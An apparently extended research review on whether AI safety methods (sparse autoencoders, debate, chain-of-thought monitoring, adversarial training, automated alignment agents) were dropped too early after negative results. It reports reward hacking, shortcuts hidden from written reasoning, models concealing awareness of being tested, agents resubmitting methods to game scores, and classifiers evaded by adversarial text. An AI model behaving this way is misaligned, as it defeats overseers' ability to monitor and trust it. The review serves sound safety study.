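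How far the result should lower confidence in SAEs depends on which of them is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is 50% confident that SAEs find the right concepts. If good SAEs had a 20% chance of beating the linear probe and bad ones had a 5% chance, losing to the probe lowers that confidence only to 46%. But if good SAEs had a 70% chance of coming close and bad ones had a 30% chance, a clear gap lowers it to 30%. The disagreement is largely about what these probabilities should be.

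Marks has the stronger case on the sparse probes. Smith and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They also call the sparse probes "distinctly worse" on unfamiliar prompts in their summary, but in the detailed results they describe the gap as generally small once a probe uses at least five latents.

His objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction experiment, though. The probe there could use everything the SAE had kept, so its success didn't depend on a few concepts being enough. The probe still did worse on unfamiliar prompts. This is the study's best evidence against these particular SAEs, although neither Marks nor Nanda discussed it in the exchange.

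One commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested another way the test might be unfair. A model may have its own concept of harm, which overlaps with the benchmark's labels but isn't identical. An SAE that found the model's concept perfectly would score lower than a probe that learned the labels. The commenter suggested using SAEs to predict the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That seems a better test of a tool for understanding models, because the right answers would come from the model itself.

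Marks wanted tests in which people use their understanding of the latents. He had worked on an example in which a classifier predicts people's jobs from short biographies and wrongly relies on their gender. A researcher can find the latents related to gender and switch them off, even without any examples that separate gender from profession. This could matter for safety, because a model that tells people what it believes and one that tells them what they want to hear may give the same answers on all the data we have. We would then have no data for training a probe to tell them apart.

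Another reader asked whether this problem would come up if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Marks's example illustrates the concern, since simply deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. He acknowledged that this made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder tasks, but he still thought it could solve problems that almost nothing else could.

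### The same comparison on 113 datasets

DeepMind's study used one task, while *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 tasks, ranging from recognising whether a headline was on the front page to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these tasks left room for improvement, and the researchers made them harder by using very little training data, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabelling some examples. For eight datasets, they also tested the probes on unfamiliar data.

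The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had several other methods available. For most comparisons, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, so the test results couldn't influence the choice. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. SAEs gave no consistent benefit under the harder conditions either.

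They also traced one failure to a latent that responded to the English words "living room" rather than to the idea of a living room. It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Their most useful finding for anyone reading positive results is that SAEs can look better than they are when the baseline is weak. When they let SAE probes use information from the whole prompt instead of only its last token, the SAEs' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When they let the baseline use the whole prompt too, the SAEs' win rate fell to 8.7%. The two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win and were repeatedly fooled by early successes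 that disappeared when they built a stronger baseline.

SAEs again helped reveal faulty data. One latent seemed to mark ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, including many that were labelled as correct. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. The researchers later found that an ordinary linear classifier could have led them to the same discovery. But Kantamneni and Engels thought SAEs made the work considerably easier, and that the classifier method might miss a problem that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

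This negative result is only partly independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, and both relied mainly on Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests on another company's model with SAEs of a different design. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no significant improvement with the newer ones, which makes it harder to blame the result on one outdated version. They acknowledge, however, that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a slight advantage.

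### SAEs against partly random versions of themselves

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active latents for each input, recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when every direction was equally common.

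They then trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with restricted versions. In some, they fixed part of the SAE at random values. In a looser version, they let the SAE's directions move during training but kept them close to their random starting points.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions of latents predict when they respond | 0.90 | 0.87 |
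| Recognising a concept from few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are easy to overstate. On reconstruction and fact editing, only the looser version came close. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58 and editing scores fell to around 0.6. The looser version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough for a direction that starts out unrelated to a concept to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it (where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

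Still, the experiment weakens the earlier evidence in favour of SAEs. Researchers had often taken latents with clear descriptions as a sign that an SAE had found the model's real concepts, but a heavily restricted SAE produces such latents nearly as often. The experiment also gives some support to Marks, because if a trained SAE and a partly random one score nearly the same at recognising concepts from a few latents, a poor score on that kind of task may be little evidence of how good an SAE is. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

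### Looking for unknown concepts

*Position*, a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, offers a way to reconcile the positive and negative results. It argues that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Detecting harmful intent is a task of the first kind, because someone has already defined harm and labelled the examples, while noticing that only the harmless prompts contained questions was a discovery.

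Explanations offered after a failure deserve suspicion, but this one is less suspect than most because finding the unexpected was one of the original reasons for building SAEs. In the 2025 exchange, Nanda had already said that this use remained promising and that his team had tested other claims.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a model's own neurons to detect harmful text, without training an SAE or using labels. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also lost to labelled classifiers, which suggests that DeepMind's result partly reflects the advantage that labels give over any method without them.

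The argument still needs a direct test, because SAEs could be useful for discovery without being better than other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues eventually found the same data problems without SAEs. In a game that Anthropic ran, four teams investigated a model with a defect that its trainers had hidden from them, and Marks later reported that searching the training data by meaning was a strong baseline. Another concern is that most of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs found only common concepts in artificial data. A safety researcher looking for unknown dangers may care most about something the model represents very rarely.

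### A challenge to the reason for building SAEs

Researchers built SAEs because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that adds its own fixed pattern to the model's activations, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If neurons can be interpreted after all, researchers have less need to train a second network to separate those responses.

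As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) revisited this belief in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron respond, whereas Shone and Dunlap studied what it contributes to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

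Other groups had come to similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAEs do. Cammarata, at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

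This last result may not hold as well for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can read 286,000 of them for every token. SAEs, which describe a layer with a few hundred latents at most, may still be more practical.

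The argument for neurons challenges SAEs differently from the probing results. Duerr and Fischer's point that a rival can make an idea less worth pursuing applies here, because neurons come with the model and need no training. The argument also raises the possibility that researchers gave up on neurons too soon when they turned to SAEs. It is too early to say whether they did, since some never stopped studying neurons and the new findings are only weeks old.

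### Whether DeepMind stopped too early

In December 2025, Lewis Smith, Nanda and six colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and now chose problems that mattered directly for safety and measured progress on those. But new SAEs kept appearing. Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse SAE latents, featured Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026 and announced a collaboration with Google DeepMind.

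Anthropic kept using SAEs in its safety work. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them "a valuable tool" for studying worrying behaviour, such as a model noticing that it is being tested. It also describes a new kind of SAE that summarises a whole turn of conversation instead of each token. A language model judged that the new SAE's latents described the turn more fully than an ordinary SAE's 77% of the time. But they picked out the right turn from a set of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary SAEs. These tests compared one SAE with another, so they can't show whether either is better than a simpler method.

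Researchers also pursued the wider idea of reading a model's activations without labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, again including Marks, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On an automated test of finding hidden flaws in a model, AI agents with this tool did better than the baselines. If the research direction is reading activations without labels, SAEs are only one version of it, and it is still very active.

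Linear probes also have practical uses. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task. Smith and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that probes would be useful for this kind of low-compute monitoring, so their negative study on SAEs also pointed towards a method that works.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had also shifted from fully decomposing models towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One of his reasons was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to look inside them. He presents the change mainly as a response to these needs, so it is weak evidence that SAEs failed.

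DeepMind's decision to reallocate effort looks reasonable. The team had several negative results, tried to repair its SAEs before shifting away from them, kept using them where they helped, and left open the possibility of returning to them. Other groups were still working on the method, so the search for evidence continued. The decision would have been premature if the team had stopped because of the harmful-intent task alone, or if everyone else had stopped too.

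The team's advice to the rest of the field had weaker support. The team argued that good uses of SAEs should have been easier to find, but that is convincing only if researchers had looked in the right places, and most of the tests involved concepts that people could already define and label. Someone deciding in 2025 whether to fund SAEs for discovery had little direct evidence for or against it.

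Whether SAEs deserve more fundamental research is still undecided. The most informative next study would probably be a contest in which teams get equal time to find a hidden flaw in a model. Some teams would use SAEs, while others would use neurons, written descriptions of activations, or only the model's outputs and training data. If the SAE teams repeatedly lost when no team had been told what flaw to look for, the case for dropping SAEs would be much stronger than it was in 2025.

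## Debate, written reasoning and adversarial training after disappointing tests

DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after several negative results. Three other safety methods also had disappointing early tests. Debate between AI systems has since had better results, though it works under narrower conditions than its supporters hoped. Reading a model's written reasoning is still a useful but incomplete check. The status of adversarial training remains unclear because the project with the disappointing results never tested it properly.

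### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so a false claim should be harder to defend than a true one. If so, developers could train models to tell the truth by training them to win debates.

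The first question is whether judges give more correct answers after a debate. Researchers test this on questions they know the answers to but the judges don't.

### The negative studies of 2022

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions mostly about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Writers who had read a story wrote short arguments for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one, each with up to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They were least accurate when they had only the story and most accurate when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations didn't help.

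In the earlier experiment, neither side answered the other, so it was hardly a debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and most of the same colleagues added a round of counter-arguments. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges who saw quotations but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences were not significant. Arguments also did not help when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

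Parrish and colleagues wrote that their first study was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. After the second, they concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension questions, though it might still help elsewhere, such as on highly technical tasks.

### What changed in 2023 and 2024

The first clear success came on the same set of reading comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, as debaters and judges. The judges saw only the passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote. They could ask questions and prolong the debate for as long as they liked, though this slightly lowered their score.

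The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story to the judge.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges 78% accurate in debates and 80% in consultancies. This was another negative result, but it was inconclusive. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so AI debate could still have had as large an advantage as human debate did. Michael and colleagues also had evidence that GPT-4 debated badly. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers, which made consultancy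 look better. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% when it argued for the right answer.

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a positive result for AI debate. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. Software also checked each quotation against the story, so the judge knew which ones were genuine. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it.

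| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | People | People with five minutes to read the story | 72% | 75% with quotations only |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People who saw only quoted passages | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People who saw only quoted passages | 78% | 80% with one adviser |
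| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People who saw only quoted passages | 88% | 78% with one adviser, 60% with no help |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI models that saw only quoted passages | 76% | 54% with one adviser, 48% with no help |

Michael and colleagues suggested that their human debates had succeeded where the 2022 ones failed because the debates could be longer, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't read the story for themselves. Later experiments count against the first two explanations. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read a transcript.

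Hiding the story from the judges is therefore the most likely explanation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage. In 2022 the judges could search the story and already had useful quotations, so the arguments could add little.

The comparison also changed, from quotations without arguments in 2022 to a single adviser who lied half the time in 2023. Michael and colleagues had no group that saw only quotations, so their judges may have benefited mainly from the evidence the debaters found. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because two opposing advisers can be much better than one unreliable adviser when the judge can't check the source, even if their arguments add nothing for a judge who can check it.

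Dropping debate in October 2022 would still have been premature. The two negative studies had tested only short exchanges in which judges could read the story, and a better test took a small team about a year. Nobody had to revive the idea, because Samuel Bowman of New York University co-wrote both the negative studies and the two successful ones that followed. Pilots for the 2023 study began in autumn 2022, so, as with clot removal for stroke, the successful test was already under way when the negative results came out.

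### Where debate stands now

More recent studies have tested debate without hiding a text from the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, on which many already had opinions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after AI debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known scientific and technological topics and had about half of their judges start with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. The improvement was significant, but only about 90 people judged these debates, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% they would get by guessing.

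The same study found mixed results for AI judges. When the researchers did not alter the judges' prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after debates, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for this kind of variation. In their tests, a strong model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline, which was the same procedure without the critic, is fairer than the older form of consultancy because no model has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong.

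The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. The gains were 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, although one of them shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs, which showed no benefit.

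Developers could check both conditions before relying on debate. However, the researchers drew the conditions from the same five pairs they were trying to explain, so they acknowledge that their account is a hypothesis. They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Their results are good evidence for asking a second model to criticise an answer, but weaker evidence for a full debate.

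All these experiments used debate to check answers, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train models with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge's approval instead of solving the problems. Its reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

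The researchers then trained the model to play both solver and critic, and rewarded the critic more when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

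This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic soon won almost every time by exploiting a weakness in the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training normally ends this way unless developers restrict the players, but they accept that a word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They haven't yet shown that the method works outside mathematics.

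Human judges also have weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* and found that manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

Debate has clearly done better since its early failures, but the results support a more modest claim than the original proposal made. Debate can help a judge who lacks information or expertise, if the judge can assess the arguments. Nobody has shown that the true answer reliably wins when the debaters are far more capable than the judge, which is the situation debate was meant for.

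### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. This helps only if the text has some connection with what determines the model's behaviour.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested that connection in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

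In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks that offered an easy way to earn points without solving the problem. The models learned to use this shortcut almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

Chen and colleagues still thought that reading a model's written reasoning was a promising way to notice bad behaviour, though not enough to rule it out. They also pointed out that their models could use the hints without writing anything down.

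METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, followed up that last point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers made the hints harder to use, so that a model needed several steps to get from the hint to the answer. The models then nearly always wrote out those steps. It is much harder for a model to leave out a calculation that it has to do in writing than a hint that it can simply follow. Many of the most worrying things an AI system might do would take complicated planning, so METR's result is more relevant to them than results from simple hints are.

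The difference between "does not always mention a hint" and "is useless for oversight" is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced an answer. If the model mentions relying on the hint, the question is nearly settled. If it says nothing, and models mention influential hints 25% of the time, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.75}{0.5\times0.75+0.5\times1}=43\%$$

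If such influences appear in models' reasoning only 2% of the time, it barely changes, falling to 49.5%. Finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence of safety, even though suspicious reasoning can be strong evidence of a problem.

Even a low rate of disclosure can be useful if the behaviour is frequent. If a model discloses an influence 25% of the time, a developer who reads the reasoning behind ten influenced answers has a 94% chance of seeing at least one mention, provided the mentions are independent. They might not be, because a model that leaves out one kind of influence may do so every time. A developer also can't count on repeated chances if the danger is a single disastrous action.

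Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who checked only the reasoning might have thought the model had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

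The evidence therefore supports only a narrow claim, that written reasoning is informative when a task is hard enough that the model has to use it and training hasn't taught the model to leave things out. Both conditions can change. Lindsey observed that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. METR's encouraging result may not hold for them, so researchers need to repeat such tests on each new generation.

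### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails, adding them to its training data and repeating the process. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to use it to build a system that would never describe an injury when continuing a story. A classifier would block any continuation it rated as too likely to contain an injury. Contractors looked for injurious text that the classifier would let through, and Redwood trained the classifier on what they found. Fictional injuries stood in for real catastrophes, where even one failure would be too many.

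Redwood Research's injury classifier project fell well short of its goal. According to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, the system still failed on randomly chosen text, and adversarial training had neither reduced the rate of those failures nor eliminated the most blatant failures. After the results were out, a researcher took about 40 minutes to find a graphic injury that the classifier rated 99.9% likely to be harmless. Redwood also regretted that its first announcement had been too positive, so the early mistake here was presenting a disappointing result as a success.

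Yet Redwood Research wrote that it hadn't "successfully demonstrated a negative result" either, because poor choices in training could explain the failure. Its best evidence for this is that the classifier hadn't learned what the contractors' examples were supposed to teach. People had labelled 79% of the contractors' rewritten passages in the training data as injurious, but with a cut-off of 50%, the classifier rated more than 99% of similar held-back passages harmless. The failure is therefore weak evidence against training that does teach a classifier to recognise such passages. Redwood had also used small models and only about 6,000 adversarial examples.

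Redwood suspected other flaws as well. Its instructions had led contractors to submit mostly borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. Redwood had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the contractors' tools, so contractors could keep using the same few tactics. Finally, the classifier could fail because it couldn't recognize that a passage described an injury. Using a larger model might have fixed that, but researchers would have learned little about how to stop a capable system from deliberately causing harm.

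Redwood identified these flaws after the failure and labelled its ideas for fixing them "informed speculation", so they deserve some suspicion. The poor result on the held-back passages is more convincing because it measures whether the training worked. It shows that this version of adversarial training was inadequate, but not that a better one would succeed. Other researchers had already spent years trying to make classifiers withstand deliberate attacks, with limited success, which is a reason for modest expectations. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check, made less progress than it wanted over several months, and stopped.

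The project is good evidence against expecting extreme reliability from a first attempt with many mistakes, but weak evidence about what careful adversarial training could achieve. A more informative test would set two standards in advance. The classifier would first have to recognise nearly all of a held-back set of adversarial examples, including blatant ones. New contractors would then spend a fixed number of hours searching for serious failures. If a classifier met the first standard and the contractors still found failures easily, that would cast doubt on adversarial training itself.

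## Which lessons from medicine apply to AI safety

AI safety researchers can often repeat a failed experiment much sooner than doctors can, so they should find it easier to correct a mistaken negative result. A test of debate between AI systems succeeded about a year after the negative results of 2022, while the FDA approved renal denervation almost ten years after it failed its large trial in January 2014. Other differences between the fields make such mistakes harder to correct in AI safety.

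Nobody has measured how often researchers in either field abandon good ideas, so the third column of this table is inference. The last column shows whether published evidence supports the difference itself.

| Feature | How AI safety differs from medicine | Effect on premature abandonment | Is the difference documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Many experiments take hours or days, not years | Less likely | Yes |
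| Subject | Models change within months, human biology hardly at all | Less likely if people retest, more likely if they keep citing old results | Yes |
| Research practice | Fewer rules about registration and statistics | More likely, because readers can't easily recognise an inconclusive result | Partly |
| Concentration | A few companies hold the strongest models | More likely for ideas that need those models | Partly |
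| Stakes | Wrongly trusting a safety method might be impossible to undo | More likely, if people demand as much evidence to study a method as to rely on it | No |

### What cheap repetition can fix

The trial that decides whether a drug wins approval may cost $30 million to $150 million and take years, according to Prasad and Makary (2026) in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. AI safety experiments can be much cheaper and faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described AI agents that invent ways to make a model safer and then test them. Each test trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and running an agent cost roughly $4 an hour.

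The study covered ten failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results as they went. On each of three to five benchmarks, they tried to close the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

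The best method for each failure closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, it also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

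They also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. On these tasks, being able to try again seems to have mattered more than the starting direction.

If an AI safety method fails because of a coding error, a bad setting or an unlucky seed, a researcher can find out the same day, which lowers the risk of abandoning the method too early.

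The scoring rule is less encouraging because Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that stopped two kinds of jailbreak but did nothing about a third would score the same as a useless one. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the abilities check and scored above zero, but some of those ideas may have been worth another attempt.

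### What it cannot fix

Tests that are easy to run often repeat the same version of an idea. In the automated study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used one family of training techniques. A hundred failures within one approach would be weak evidence about whether a different approach works. When the researchers made agents propose something more novel, the resulting method did much better than the usual one in a separate audit of power seeking, but worse in an audit of sycophancy.

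Tests that are easy to run also make it easier to persist with a bad idea. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

Many important failures don't show up in a 30-minute experiment. Some may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and others have no benchmark yet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive further training. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

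Even very large tests provide little evidence about whether a safety method reduces rare failures. Suppose a method might have halved the rate of harmful answers. Kaur calculates that if the original rate was below about 1 in 70,000, then 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would not change the odds that the method worked by even a factor of two. If the original rate was 1 in 100, 138 prompts without a harmful answer would be enough to change the odds by that much.

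*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) points out that AI agents share training data and often the same underlying model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If ten agents misread a result in the same way, their agreement adds very little evidence, and the error may go unnoticed. The paper also includes deciding which research directions to pursue among the tasks that people judge badly and can't easily check. It presents an argument rather than an experiment, but the argument applies directly to anyone who lets agents decide when to abandon a research direction.

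Agents can give up for bad reasons. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four research projects that agents built on 2025 models tried to complete. In one, a mistake in coding the baseline led the agents to drop the project's main idea. In another, they tried to detect jailbreaks by checking whether a model's answers to the same prompt varied. This failed, but they found out why. Well-trained models refuse in almost identical words, so their answers look consistent and the detector treats the prompt as safe. These are two anecdotes about older models, but the second shows that a negative result can be useful if researchers find out what caused it.

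### Results that expire

The vitamin E trial of 2000 is still good evidence today because human biology barely changes. The devices in the 2013 stroke trials, however, were outdated by the time the results appeared. In AI safety, both the systems researchers study and the tools they use change.

METR's research on programmers probably includes a negative result that no longer holds. In early 2025, METR studied experienced programmers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In a second experiment, begun that August, ten of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), and 47 other programmers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

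METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did a year earlier, but calls the new data "only very weak evidence" of how much. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI would have helped most. The early stroke trials probably lost promising patients in much the same way. As more people adopt a tool, it becomes harder to test whether an old negative result still holds.

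Positive results also go out of date. METR's encouraging 2025 finding about written reasoning may not hold for newer models, so a company that still relies on it could have a safeguard that no longer works.

Some negative results still hold when better models arrive. The claim that "the next model will fix it" is as easy to abuse as "the doctors used the wrong catheter". It was reasonable for AI debate in 2023, because GPT-4 had measurable weaknesses as a debater. A new release is a reason to rerun a small test, but it is a reason to continue a whole programme only if there is a specific weakness that a better model should remove.

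### A randomized trial of AI and biology

Even a randomized trial of AI, the kind of study closest to medical practice, is easy to misread. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. After eight weeks, 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) had completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%).

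In this trial, the "benefit" of AI is a danger, so a negative result would be good news instead of the usual bad news. A false negative would lead people to underestimate a risk, not to drop a useful treatment as it would in medicine.

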